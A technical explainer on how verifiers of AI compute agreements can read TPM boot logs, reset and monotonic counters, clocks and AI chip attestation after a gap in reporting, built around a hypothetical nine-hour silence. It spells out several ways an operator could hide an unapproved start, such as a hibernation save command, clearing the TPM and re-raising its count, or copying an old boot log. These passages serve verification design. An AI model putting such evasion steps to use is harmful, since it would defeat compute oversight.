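# Forensic evidence from secure boot logs, monotonic counters and clocks after AI chip resets

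## What a silent AI chip is and which records survive a reset

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-centre processor for training or running AI models, such as NVIDIA's H100. Operators usually install eight in one server, beside ordinary processors that run the operating system and hand out the work. Some recent AI chips, including the H100, can produce an attestation report, a statement of the chip's configuration and firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device). The chip signs the report with a key that stays inside it. The verifier is the party that requests and checks these reports. At present, verifiers are mostly cloud customers who want to know that a rented machine runs what the provider promised before they send it private data. Researchers on AI governance would give the same role to a regulator or to the other side of an international agreement. In that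 setting, the operator, who runs the chips, is the party whose compliance is in question.

When an AI chip's reports stop and later resume, the interval between the last accepted report and the next one is called a silence. A reset often occurs during a silence and erases much of what the hardware held. Some records survive, such as counters, firmware versions, clock readings and parts of certain logs. These are most of the evidence a verifier has for checking the operator's explanation of the silence.

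### How attestation works, and why it stops

To start the exchange, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, to a program on the server, which passes it to the chip through the driver, the operating-system software that controls the chip. The chip gathers its measurements, which are hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the firmware it has loaded, together with some of its settings. It signs the nonce and the measurements as one message, and the report returns by the same route. The verifier then checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate and that the nonce is the one it just sent, since an old report would contain an old nonce. Finally, it compares the measurements with the reference measurements, the hashes that the manufacturer publishes for each approved firmware release.

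A report describes the chip at one moment. If the verifier asks every hour, good reports at 22:00 and 23:00 don't directly show the chip's state at 22:30, although some changes in between would leave traces. Reports from current chips also don't list the work done, so a chip that trains a forbidden model on approved firmware can still produce a flawless report.

The chip also reports only in answer to requests, and both requests and answers pass through software and cables that the operator controls. To the verifier, a cut cable, a crashed program, a driver update, a lapsed certificate, a dead chip, a power failure and an operator blocking the requests all look the same. Silence alone therefore does not establish that the chip lost power, and an operator needs no technical skill to cause the silence.

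### Where a server keeps its records

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or equivalent firmware, in the host server. Its lasting memory holds keys, a clock value and counters, including a reset count that normally rises by one at each restart. A reset clears its Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), which software can otherwise only extend with new hashes. Many servers use measured boot, which records a hash of each start-up component before running it. The hashes go into the PCRs, and a readable list of the same components, the event log, goes into the server's ordinary memory. On request, the TPM signs a quote, a statement of the PCR values, the clock and the reset counters.

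All of this concerns the host. The TPM holds almost nothing about the eight AI chips on the same board, and a chip can restart without changing anything in the TPM.

Each AI chip has its own root of trust, the hardware and first code on which its other security checks depend. The root of trust holds the private signing key and facts that the manufacturer fixes permanently by burning microscopic fuses. It also carries out secure boot, refusing firmware that lacks a valid signature. Measurements of the running firmware are lost when the chip resets, and the next start-up measures whatever firmware then loads. Measurements taken after a reset therefore describe the current firmware, not the firmware that ran before.

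The management controller is a small separate computer on the server's main board that lets staff switch the machine on and off remotely. It draws standby power, so it keeps running while the host is off, as long as electricity still reaches the server. It has its own clock and logs events such as lost power, restored power and overheating. Of all the machine's records, this log comes closest to a chronological account of what happened while the chip was silent, but it is weak evidence because on most servers the entries are unsigned and an administrator can clear them.

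### Four kinds of reset

Operators use "reset" for events that have different effects. A driver reload stops and restarts the driver, often to update it, while the host and chip stay powered. On recent NVIDIA chips, the driver also loads part of the chip's firmware, so that part restarts too. A chip-only reset restarts one accelerator, usually to clear a fault, while the host keeps running. A host reboot restarts the main processors and operating system, and normally resets the AI chips as well. In a full power loss, even the management controller goes down.

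| Event | What it erases | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Driver reload | Running jobs; encrypted sessions between driver and chip; the tally of memory errors since the driver last started | PCRs, event log and reset count; the chip's keys, fuses and stored firmware |
| Chip-only reset | As above, plus the chip's loaded firmware and its measurements | PCRs, event log and reset count; the chip's keys, fuses and stored firmware |
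| Host reboot | PCRs and event log, which start-up fills again; normally the running state of every AI chip | The TPM's keys, counters and clock, with the reset count one higher; the management controller's log; disks |
| Full power loss | As for a host reboot, plus the management controller's running state | The TPM's keys, counters and last saved clock value, with the reset count one higher; the controller's stored log; disks; fuses and stored firmware |

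A verifier who collects only TPM quotes will miss a driver reload or a chip-only reset. A reboot and a power cut both appear in the quote, but they raise the reset count by the same amount, so the verifier cannot use the count to distinguish them. The verifier often can distinguish them using the management controller's log, if nobody has cleared it. After an orderly shutdown with the power cable still connected, the host is off but the controller keeps logging.

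A reset erases mostly details of the chip's current state, such as which firmware is loaded and which jobs are running, and leaves mostly totals and version numbers. A total that has risen between two readings proves that something happened between them, but not exactly when.

### What the chips may have been doing

The most ordinary explanation for a silent chip is that it was off or broken for the whole interval, perhaps because the power failed or a part needed replacing. The chip may also have had power but sat idle because the network was down or the reporting program had crashed. Neither case breaks any rule except the duty to report. The two cases differ in the records, because an idle server's clocks keep advancing while a dead server's may not.

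A chip may also have kept working on approved firmware during the silence while the operator withheld its reports. This is hard to rule out because it requires no reset or firmware change and alters nothing that the measurements cover, so they all still match when the reports resume.

The operator might instead run the work on firmware that the verifier never approved, or go back to an older release with a known flaw (called rollback), and then restore the approved version before reporting resumes. That takes at least two firmware starts, one into the other version and one back. Finally, someone may have moved the chip to another server. The chip's key and fuses go with it, but the old server's TPM stays behind, and that TPM's counters show at most that the old server stopped and started. Any record of the work is in the second server, which the verifier may not know exists.

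Several of these histories can also occur one after another in a single night, and eight chips may not all have the same history. In practice, the verifier checks each history against the surviving records and rules out those that are inconsistent with them.

### Who wants this evidence, and how far to trust it

Much of the interest in on-chip evidence comes from research on how states could check each other's AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from a team centred on the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent layers of verification, one of which relies on security features inside the AI chips. That layer requires secure boot that is at least tamper-evident, so that nobody can disable it discreetly, and a protected key with which the chip's system software can sign messages. The paper treats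 switching off an optional feature as tampering, so its concern covers deliberately silencing a chip. It also outlines a design in which chips sign certificates for the work they do, under a permanent form of secure boot that might prevent an operator from deleting a certificate or declining to make one.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focuses more on chip location and total compute. It compares inspectors and security cameras, which states could use immediately, with chips that attest to their own location, which would probably need better protection for the signing key. It also describes compute accounting, in which a data centre shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The hours when a chip is silent add to the unverified total. *Flexible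 Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, goes furthest, proposing a separate processor sealed in with the AI chip to sign claims about how the chip is used.

Baker and colleagues think the protections built into today's AI chips, and into their immediate successors, are unlikely to withstand attack. Researchers have already defeated hardware security features from several leading companies, in some cases on small budgets. Baker and colleagues mostly blame incentives. Chip designers sacrifice security for speed and early release, and they seldom pay outside specialists to test their products. A verifier may also distrust whoever designed or made the chip, and probably would in any arrangement between the United States and China. Hardware flaws are usually permanent, and the paper estimates that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.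 Baker and colleagues still allow that existing mechanisms may be secure enough.

How much this matters depends on the operator. The paper deals with determined states, and a cloud company with a gap in its reports is a much weaker adversary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) separates commercial, non-state and nation-state adversaries for this reason, and argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspection does, rather than impossible. By that standard, the records left after a reset are worth reading even on imperfect chips, though every conclusion drawn from them depends on the signing keys being safe.

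No law or international agreement in force in early December 2026 appears to require attestation reports from AI chips. Ansari found in April that the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. The closest thing to a requirement is the Chip Security Act, a bill that the US Congress has not yet passed. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), it would make the Commerce Department impose either location tracking or inventory monitoring on exports of advanced AI chips. On December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including it in the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026; Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

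Even if enacted, the Chip Security Act would fall well short of requiring attestation. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the draft's options as facility inspections, company attestations and location pings. A company attestation here is a firm's declaration, with no signature from a chip. The strictest option, a ping when the chip comes online, would show where a chip reappeared but not what it did beforehand. The Commerce Department would choose among the options, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits alone could be enough under the text a House committee passed in March.

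Faisal reports that, under a rule NVIDIA announced on November 30, "neocloud" customers (cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US will have to run Fleet Intelligence, an NVIDIA program that can keep track of chips so that the US government can audit them. The requirement is NVIDIA's own condition of business, intended to find smuggled chips.

### The case of the nine-hour silence

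Suppose an agreement requires regular reports from a server with eight AI chips. At 22:00 the verifier accepts a report from each chip and a quote from the host's TPM. Nothing more arrives until 07:00, when all eight chips and the TPM answer again. The operator says there was one power cut.

The reset count was 41 in the 22:00 quote and 43 in the 07:00 quote. Over those nine hours, the TPM's clock advanced two hours. The firmware versions are the same in both quotes.

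Eight chips over nine hours make 72 chip-hours. Baker and colleagues take large-scale use of AI compute to mean thousands of chips for multiple months. Even 2,000 chips for 60 days come to 2.88 million chip-hours, 40,000 times what this server could have done overnight. A verifier would worry about the one server mainly because operators might give the same explanation for thousands of others, and because the explanation does not quite fit the reset count. One power cut should raise the count from 41 to 42, and the operator has mentioned no other restart.

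## How boot logs show which software started

A verifier looking for the unexplained restart in the nine-hour silence would naturally check the host's event log, because measured boot creates a new one at every start. The log records in some detail which software the host started, and the TPM's signature lets the verifier check that nobody has edited its hashes. The log is of limited use here, though, because it covers only one start.

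### How each stage measures the next

A server starts in stages. Firmware on the main board runs first and prepares the hardware. It then loads a boot loader, a small program that loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Under measured boot, each stage hashes the next, sends the hash to the TPM and writes an entry in the event log. The hash reaches the TPM before the new code runs, so altered code cannot prevent its own hash from being recorded.

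The TPM does not store the hash as it arrives. It joins the hash to the value already in one of its PCRs, hashes the result and puts that back in the PCR. Engineers call this extending the PCR and write it as follows, with two bars for joining end to end:

PCR(new) = HASH(PCR(old) || HASH(data))

The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the standard that defines the TPM, lets software reset a few of the 24 PCRs, such as the one for debugging, while the server runs. PCRs 0 to 15, which hold the measurements from start-up, normally return to their initial values only when the host restarts.

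There is no earlier code to check the first piece of firmware. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay warn in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, an Internet Engineering Task Force guide, that if the first measurement in PCR 0 is untrustworthy, the whole chain of measurements after it is in question.

### Checking the log against the quote

One PCR can hold the combined result of thousands of measurements, and nobody can recover the separate hashes from the final value. The verifier therefore needs the log, which is ordinary data that an administrator can edit. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), which sets out what start-up firmware must measure, treats the log as untrusted and uses the PCR values to validate it.

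To do this, the verifier replays the log. It starts from the PCR's initial value, applies the formula to each entry in order and compares the result with the value in the quote. The example below uses a toy formula with two-digit hashes. Each extension joins the PCR's value and the entry's hash into a four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. The example puts all three entries in one PCR, but a real server would spread them over several.

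| Log entry | Hash in the log | Joined number | PCR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 25 | 0025 | 25 |
| Boot loader | 61 | 2561 | 39 |
| Kernel | 38 | 3938 | 58 |

The TPM signs a quote containing the value 58. An operator who started an unapproved boot loader might edit the log before handing it over, but each kind of edit changes the result.

| Edit to the log | Steps in the replay | Final value |
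|---|---|---|
| Delete the boot loader's entry | 25, 16 | 16 |
| Change the boot loader's hash from 61 to 73 | 25, 51, 94 | 94 |
| Swap the boot loader and the kernel | 25, 16, 12 | 12 |

With a hash this short, a forger could hide one altered log entry by altering another. For example, after changing the boot loader's hash to 73, the forger could change the kernel's from 38 to 02, and the replay would end at 58 again. Real TPMs commonly use SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute.

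In practice, the quote contains a single hash of all the chosen PCRs, so the server sends the PCR values separately. The verifier confirms that these values reproduce the signed hash before replaying the log.

This check does not cover the whole log. Entries that the standards label "no action" carry background information that the firmware never extends into a PCR, so anyone could alter them without affecting the replay. The text beside a hash can also be unprotected. A boot loader's entry, for example, contains the program's hash and file path, but only the hash goes into the PCR. A verifier should therefore identify a boot loader by its hash and treat the path as a hint.

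A correct replay confirms only which hashes went into the PCRs. One of them may belong to a forbidden kernel, so the verifier still has to compare each hash with the reference measurements.

### What a log shows after a silence

The PCRs divide the measurements by subject, with code mostly in even-numbered registers and settings in odd-numbered ones. The allocation below combines lists from Fedorkow and colleagues and from TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, which documents widely used open-source firmware.

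| PCR | What goes into it | What a change after a silence may mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The main board's firmware | A firmware update, or unapproved firmware |
| 1 | Firmware settings, including the boot order | Someone changed a setting or chose another device to start from |
| 2, 3 | Start-up code and settings of add-in cards | Someone added, removed or updated a card |
| 4, 5 | The boot loader, each attempt to start one, and the disk's layout | The host started another system, or started from another disk |
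| 7 | Whether secure boot is on, and which keys and programs it accepts or blocks | Someone switched secure boot off, or a routine update changed its lists |
| 8, 9 | Measurements by the boot loader, on Linux usually including the kernel and its options | A kernel update, or an unapproved kernel |
| 10 | Files that Linux measures after start-up | Different programs ran, or the same ones ran in a different order |

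The log also contains traces of what people did during startup. The Trusted Computing Group's firmware specification requires an entry for every attempt to launch a boot loader, and another if the boot loader returns control to the firmware. A log might therefore show that the server tried to start from a network or a USB stick before it started from its disk. If someone opened the firmware's settings menu and the server then continued without restarting, the firmware should record that too. At the end of its stage, the firmware extends a marker called the separator into each of PCRs 0 to 7. Anything later software adds to those registers comes after the separator, so an operating system can't add an entry that appears to come from the firmware.

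The information that firmware leaves out matters more for the nine-hour case. PCRs are supposed to have the same values each time the same software starts with the same settings, so that a verifier can compare them with a reference. TianoCore therefore excludes anything that varies between starts, such as the system clock, the boot count and the reason for the last reset. As a result, the firmware's part of the log shows what started, but not when or why, or how many starts came before. Windows adds its own entries, and Debian's *win_events.go*, a source file for reading them, lists an event type for a boot counter, so a Windows log may contain a number that distinguishes one start from the next.

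### What Linux measures after start-up

The boot log mostly ends when the kernel takes over, but a server can run for months after that. Most AI servers run Linux, which can continue measuring through its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). IMA hashes a file before the kernel runs or opens it, extends the hash into PCR 10 and adds the file's hash and path to a separate list. The verifier replays this list against the quote, as it does the boot log. Intel's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) event logs* (2024) distinguishes the boot log, used to attest the start, from IMA's log, used to attest files at run time.

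Investigators of a silence can also use IMA's list of the names and hashes of programs that ran on the host since its last start. Suppose an operator says that a server came back at 05:00 and sat idle until 07:00. If the list includes a training program and the libraries it needs to send work to AI chips, investigators would have reason to question the operator's account. The list would help even when all the firmware was approved and the chips' own measurements therefore reveal nothing.

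The administrator's choice of policy determines what the list covers. A common policy measures programs and libraries as they load, along with any file that the administrator's account reads. Training code is usually a Python script, and under that policy an ordinary user's script can run with only the Python interpreter appearing in the list. The list doesn't record times, and an unchanged file normally appears once even if it runs a hundred times. IMA checks files only as the kernel loads them. Fedorkow and colleagues set aside continuous checking of programs already in memory as a harder problem that researchers are still working on.

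Linux can also use a function called kexec to replace its running kernel without restarting the hardware. The PCRs therefore keep their values, and the firmware writes no new log. IMA can record the new kernel, but only if its policy covers that step.

### Earlier starts and saved logs

A restart erases IMA's list along with the PCRs and the event log. If a server starts three times in a night, the morning log and PCR values cover only the third start. The reset count in the morning quote will have risen by three, which shows that there were two earlier starts but not which software ran in them. Investigators can identify that software only if somebody saved each log and had the TPM quote the PCRs before the next reset.

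Windows automatically keeps measured-boot logs from past starts. Microsoft's *Decode Measured Boot logs to track PCR changes* gives the folder where they are stored and describes two tools that decode them. Its example file is called 0000000005-0000000000.log. The two numbers appear to count starts and resumes from hibernation. If so, a missing number would suggest that someone had deleted a file. Linux provides the current log but keeps no archive by default, so on most AI servers past logs are available only if the operator arranged to copy them.

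Saved boot logs have helped investigators catch real intrusions. Microsoft's guide to finding BlackLotus, malware that gets past Windows secure boot and runs before the operating system, recommends comparing the logs from successive boots. On an infected machine, the log from the boot when the malware became active lists two extra components. Measured boot recorded them even though secure boot had failed to block them.

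In that case the machine's owner was the victim and wanted an accurate log. A saved log without a matching quote is much weaker evidence when the owner is the suspect, because the PCR values that could confirm it are gone and anyone who controls the disk can rewrite the file. Forging a log takes little skill, since the operator can copy the one from the server's last ordinary start. The firmware's entries contain no clock reading or boot count, so the copy should look exactly like the genuine log of another ordinary start.

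An unsupported log still has some value as evidence against the operator. Few operators would invent a record of an unapproved kernel, so a saved log that lists one deserves to be taken seriously. An unsupported log that lists only approved software is little better as evidence than the operator's own word.

A TPM quote stored before a reset can help show which software had started. The tpm.dev tutorial *What Attestation is* (2021) lists the reset count and a hash of the PCRs among the data the TPM signs in a quote. Suppose the server had quoted itself during the start with reset count 42 and stored the result. Once the count reaches 43, the TPM will not sign another quote with 42 in it, so the operator could not have made the stored quote afterwards. Together with the saved log, the quote would show which software ran at the beginning of that start. It would not cover programs that IMA measured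 after the quote, and an operator with something to hide could withhold it and say that nobody had taken one.

### Innocent mismatches

A log can fail its check even if nobody has tampered with it. Sometimes the replay fails because part of the log is missing. The firmware records its last few events after the kernel's start-up code has asked for the log, so the kernel has to fetch them from a second table and join the two parts, according to the Linux kernel's documentation. Software that skips this step collects a log that is too short. Boot loaders also add measurements, and Dasharo, an open-source firmware project, cautions that failing to reconstruct some PCRs does not point to a firmware fault. The check can also fail because of timing. If Linux measures another file into PCR 10 between the quote and the reading of the PCR values, the values no longer match the signed hash, and the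 quote has to be taken again.

Faulty but legitimate firmware also causes false alarms. *Attestation readiness verifier for TPM reliability* (Choudhary, 2025) describes a Microsoft tool that reports a machine as "possibly attestable" when it finds a problem with the PCRs, and advises restarting the machine as a first step. This is sensible for an office laptop, but restarting a machine after an unexplained silence would erase the log and PCR values that an investigator needed, and would raise the reset count by one.

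In other cases the log replays correctly but contains hashes the verifier has never seen. Firmware updates, kernel updates and new network cards all cause this. Routine updates also change secure boot's lists of accepted and blocked programs. On Windows, the system log records each successful update to these lists, according to Microsoft's *Secure Boot DB and DBX variable update events*. The verifier can look for such an entry, or check whether the operator's other servers changed in the same way at about the same time.

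Sometimes there is no reference measurement to compare with. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* gives values for each software release of its systems, but only for PCRs that stay the same across machines and configurations. For firmware settings and disk layout, the best reference is usually an earlier log from the same server. ZEDEDA's *Host Platform Configuration PCR 1 Interpretation Guide* adds that some manufacturers depart from the specification, and that the cause of a change can be hard to identify without the logs from before and after it. A verifier should therefore keep the full log with every accepted quote.

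Flaws have also let attackers forge PCR values after a computer slept. In *A Bad Dream*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2018) reported two such flaws. Hardware makers had to correct one through firmware updates. The other was in a start-up program called tboot, and the researchers supplied a patch for it.

### Two resets, one log

In the nine-hour case, the verifier kept the log that came with the 22:00 quote, when the reset count was 41. The 07:00 log is from the boot with count 43. If that log replays to the signed PCR values, and its firmware, settings, boot loader and kernel all match the earlier log, then the host was running its approved start-up software again by morning and nobody had left a lasting change in its firmware or boot settings.

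Neither log covers the start with count 42. The host may have started normally when the power came back, and a technician who saw an error message may have restarted it. Or the host may have started another operating system from a USB stick, run work on the AI chips for a while and then restarted into the approved one. Either sequence involves two starts and leaves the same 07:00 log.

Secure boot does little to rule out the second possibility. If secure boot stayed on, the other system needed a boot loader with a signature that the firmware accepts, but common versions of Linux have one. An administrator may also have switched secure boot off for one start and on again for the next, in which case the 07:00 log would record only that it was on.

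The operator could use a saved log and a stored quote showing count 42 to establish which software started. If the server ran Linux with its usual settings, probably neither exists. IMA's list, if the verifier collected it at 07:00, names programs that ran after the second restart. The TPM's clock advanced two hours during the silence, but the list has no times in it, so it could cover most of those two hours or only the last few minutes.

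## How reset counters reveal restarts

In the nine-hour case, the verifier can detect the start with count 42 only because the TPM counts its resets. Without the count, the 07:00 quote would look like one taken after a single power cut.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) explains the purpose of the reset count with an example. A machine attests while running trusted software, enters an untrusted state, carries out a transaction, then resets and attests to the trusted software again. Both quotes are genuine and their PCR values match, so a verifier comparing only those values would assume that the transaction took place on trusted software. But the second quote has a higher reset count, so the verifier can tell that the machine's state may have changed in between. On an AI server, the transaction might be a training run under an unapproved operating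 system.

### What raises each counter

The reset count (resetCount in the standard) goes up by one whenever the TPM starts without its previous state. That happens when the host reboots, and when it starts again after a shutdown or a power cut. The standard also forbids any software method of resetting the TPM that leaves the host running. The count goes up only once the firmware's start-up command to the TPM succeeds, so a server that has power for only a second may not raise it. No command sets the count to a chosen value. It is a 32-bit number, so a server restarting every minute would take more than 8,000 years to exceed its maximum.

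A second counter, restartCount, tracks interruptions that leave most of the TPM's state intact. It goes up when the host wakes from sleep or hibernation, and at a dynamic launch, in which the processor begins a fresh chain of measurements without rebooting. Despite its name, the counter goes back to zero at an ordinary reboot.

| Event | Reset count | Restart count |
|---|---|---|
| Reboot, or start after a shutdown or power cut | Up by one | Zero |
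| Wake from sleep or hibernation | Unchanged | Up by one |
| Dynamic launch | Unchanged | Up by one |
| Replacing the Linux kernel with kexec | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| AI chip reset or driver reload | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| TPM2_Clear, a command that prepares the TPM for a new owner | Zero | Zero |

Zeroing the restart count at each reset matters to an investigator who is counting starts, but it does little harm to a verifier who only wants to know whether to trust the machine now, because the higher reset count already shows that everything may have changed.

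The TPM classifies a start partly by the command it received at the last shutdown. Before hibernation, the operating system sends the TPM a command to save its full state. The next boot then raises the restart count but not the reset count, even though the firmware runs again and measures whatever it loads. The save command needs no password, so an administrator could also send it before an ordinary reboot. An operator could therefore start an unapproved system overnight and add only one to the reset count.

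| Step | Reset count | Restart count |
|---|---|---|
| The approved system answers at 22:00 | 41 | 0 |
| The host shuts down as if to hibernate, then starts an unapproved system | 41 | 1 |
| The host shuts down normally, then starts the approved system | 42 | 0 |

At 07:00 the verifier would see the same reset count as after a single power cut. A rise in the reset count therefore gives only the minimum number of starts. Data-centre servers seldom sleep or hibernate, so a restart count above zero is worth investigating unless the server routinely uses dynamic launch.

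### Clearing the TPM

A company might use TPM2_Clear before selling a server. The command zeroes both counts and the clock, empties the owner's passwords and deletes any storage areas the owner defined, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3* (2025). It takes no special equipment. Many servers offer it in the firmware's settings menu, and the program described in tpm2-tools' *tpm2_clear(1)* sends it from the command line.

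The trace it leaves depends on the attestation key, the TPM key that signs quotes. TPM keys belong to families called hierarchies, most of which are derived from their own secret seed. The endorsement hierarchy contains the keys that identify the TPM, and the manufacturer can certify these keys. The storage hierarchy contains the owner's keys. The server's firmware uses the platform hierarchy.

TPM2_Clear replaces the storage seed with a new random one, so the TPM can never again use existing attestation keys in the storage hierarchy. The command keeps the endorsement seed but changes another secret that protects keys in the endorsement hierarchy. Only the primary keys there can be recovered, because the TPM derives them directly from the seed and can rebuild them whenever software supplies the same templates.

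With most attestation keys, the verifier will notice that the TPM was cleared because the old key stops signing. The operator then has to register a new key, and can use the endorsement key, which survives clearing, to show that the new key is in the same TPM. A new key does not prove that anyone cleared the TPM, because an operator can create one at any time and reinstalling the operating system often leads to one. A replacement main board normally brings a different TPM, which the verifier can recognise by its different endorsement key.

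If the attestation key is a primary key in the endorsement hierarchy, the operator can recreate it after TPM2_Clear and keep signing with it. The verifier would then see the same key with a lower reset count, which only TPM2_Clear can cause. But the operator could raise the count again by restarting the server. Forty-two restarts at five minutes each would take three and a half hours, after which the 07:00 quote would carry the same key and a count of 42. The operator could also move the TPM's clock forward to match.

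A companion command, TPM2_ClearControl, can disable TPM2_Clear, but whoever holds the platform hierarchy's authorisation can enable it again. That authorisation normally belongs to the server's firmware, which the operator may control. The verifier is better protected if it requires an attestation key from the storage hierarchy, because no such key survives a clearing. However, the TPM obfuscates the counts in quotes signed by these keys.

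### Disguised counts

The TPM disguises the counts for privacy. The clock and the two counters together can be distinctive enough to identify a machine, which would let an observer link signatures from two keys that the owner wanted to keep separate. When a key outside the endorsement and platform hierarchies signs a quote, the TPM first adds a constant to each counter:

reported count = (true count + constant) mod 2^32

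The TPM also adds a constant to its firmware version number. It derives all these constants from a secret and the key's identity, so they stay the same for the life of the key and differ between keys.

Suppose a key's constant for the reset count is 2,718,281,800. True counts of 41 and 43 then appear as 2,718,281,841 and 2,718,281,843. The verifier cannot recover the true counts from these numbers, but the difference is still two. With a larger constant, the sum can reach 2^32 (4,294,967,296) and start again from zero. If the constant is 4,294,967,254, a count of 41 appears as 4,294,967,295 and a count of 43 appears as 1. The verifier corrects for this by adding 2^32 to any negative difference, which again gives two.

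In the nine-hour case, the counts of 41 and 43 are probably true totals, because only about one in four million constants would put a disguised count below 1,000.

The difference between the two counts does not show how many times the host reset if the key has changed. Suppose the 22:00 quote reports 2,718,281,841 and the 07:00 quote, signed by a new key with a different constant, reports 1,414,213,543. These numbers are equally consistent with one reset, two or 300.

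The TPM2_GetTime command produces a signed time report that gives the counts twice. For a storage-hierarchy key, one copy is obfuscated as usual and the other is not, so subtracting one from the other gives the key's constant. A verifier who collects one of these reports when registering each key can convert the counts in every later quote to true totals and compare them across a change of key. The command needs authorisation from the TPM's privacy administrator, who is normally the operator on an operator's server, so the verifier has to make the report a condition of accepting the key. If the verifier waits until after a gap in reporting to request it, the old key may be gone.

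### Counters that software can create

Besides the TPM's built-in reset count, software can create its own monotonic counters in the TPM's non-volatile memory. Each is a 64-bit number that the command TPM2_NV_Increment raises by one. A program could use such a counter to number its reports, so that a missing number would show that somebody had withheld a report. Ordinary quotes don't include these counters, so the verifier has to request a signed reading separately.

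An operator cannot lower one of these counters by deleting and recreating it. The TPM stores the highest value that any deleted counter reached, and a new counter's first increment takes it above every earlier value. If the operator deletes a counter at 500 and recreates it, the first reading will be at least 501.

That reading could look like an ordinary increment, so the rule alone does not reveal the deletion. The verifier can make the deletion detectable by attaching a policy to the counter that allows only commands approved with the verifier's signature to increment it. The operator could still delete the counter and create an identical one, but the new counter would have no value until the verifier approved its first increment. Such a counter would also reveal the 42 restarts described above, because TPM2_Clear deletes counters that the owner defined.

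#### Why some counters jump after a power cut

Frequent writes wear out the TPM's non-volatile memory, so the standard defines an "orderly" type, kept in RAM, for counters that are incremented often. The TPM copies the value to non-volatile memory at a proper shutdown and whenever a set number of the counter's low-order bits roll over to zero.

After an unclean power loss, the stored copy may be out of date. The TPM must not repeat a value it has already reported, so it raises the counter to the highest value it could have reached before the next copy. In the Trusted Computing Group's example, the stored value is 0173A1 in hexadecimal and the last three digits roll over, so the TPM replaces them with FFF.

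| | Hexadecimal | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value | 0173A1 | 95,137 |
| Value after the unclean start | 017FFF | 98,303 |
| Jump | 000C5E | 3,166 |

The counter comes back at 98,303 whether software had raised it 3,166 times since the last copy or not at all. A verifier that uses an orderly counter to number reports or jobs therefore can't tell how many of those 3,166 increments happened. An operator could raise the counter a few thousand times, cut the power and attribute the whole rise to the outage. An ordinary counter avoids this problem because the TPM writes it to non-volatile memory at every increment.

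The jump can itself be evidence, however, because a proper shutdown does not cause one. Suppose an orderly counter in the nine-hour case read 95,137 at 22:00 and nobody incremented it overnight. If it still read 95,137 at 07:00, every shutdown in between was proper, which would contradict the operator's story of a power cut. A reading of 98,303 would be consistent with a power cut, but also with a crash or with the operator deliberately pulling the plug. A counter already at the top of its range, such as 98,303 (hex 017FFF), would read the same in all of these cases.

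### What the reset count leaves out

The reset count does not include resets that affect only the AI chips, so any count of those has to come from the chips themselves. An unchanged reset count also does not show that one operating system ran continuously on the host, because neither waking from hibernation nor kexec changes the count.

A reset counter increases by two whether two resets happen within a minute of each other or eight hours apart. The clock reading in the quote can help distinguish these cases, but explaining the resets requires other evidence.

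Innocent resets are common. Kernel crashes, hardware faults and many kinds of maintenance cause them. A TPM that fails its self-test stays in failure mode until the host restarts, and updating the TPM's firmware may also require a restart. Some servers also restart themselves partway through start-up, for instance after applying a changed firmware setting. If the firmware had already sent the TPM its start-up command by then, one press of the power button would add two to the reset count.

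All of this assumes a physical TPM. A virtual machine usually has a TPM that the host simulates in software, and whoever runs the host may be able to restore an older copy of it, including its counts. An operator under investigation would often run the host, so the verifier should ask for quotes from the physical server's TPM.

### A rise of two and a claim of one power cut

If the same attestation key signed both quotes in the nine-hour case, the rise of two means that the host started afresh at least twice, so the operator's account is at least incomplete. Clearing the TPM and restarting it 43 times would produce the same numbers, but an operator doing this to hide a restart would presumably have stopped at 42, so that the counter rose by only one.

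The operator may still be right that there was only one power cut, since the server may have restarted itself during start-up. Or the operator may have rebooted the host twice without a power cut. The rise does not show how long each start lasted or whether the AI chips did any work.

The verifier can also check the server's earlier quotes. If the count also rose by two at previous planned reboots, this model probably restarts itself during start-up, and a rise of two after a power cut is normal. If it rose by one each time, the extra reset needs another explanation.

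Quotes from other servers on the same power supply can also help show whether a power cut was the cause. If all their counts rose by two overnight, the supply may have failed twice, or the power may have flickered as it returned. If the others rose by one, something happened to this server alone. If none of them rose, and they have no backup power that this server lacks, there was probably no power cut. The operator controls those servers too, but would have had to restart all of them during the night to fake a shared power cut.

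## What the AI chip itself records and signs

The TPM's reset count covers only the host, so the verifier needs records from the eight AI chips to learn whether they restarted during the nine-hour silence. NVIDIA's H100 and its successors sign reports that are hard to forge but describe only the chip's current state. The chips also keep totals and error records that go back into the silent period, but these are unsigned and reach the verifier through software that the operator controls.

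### How an H100 starts

NVIDIA leaves much of the chip's security design unpublished. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together from patents, NVIDIA's public statements and open-source code, and by tracing calls between the driver and an H100. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the start-up chain for driver developers and matches the paper's account of the main steps.

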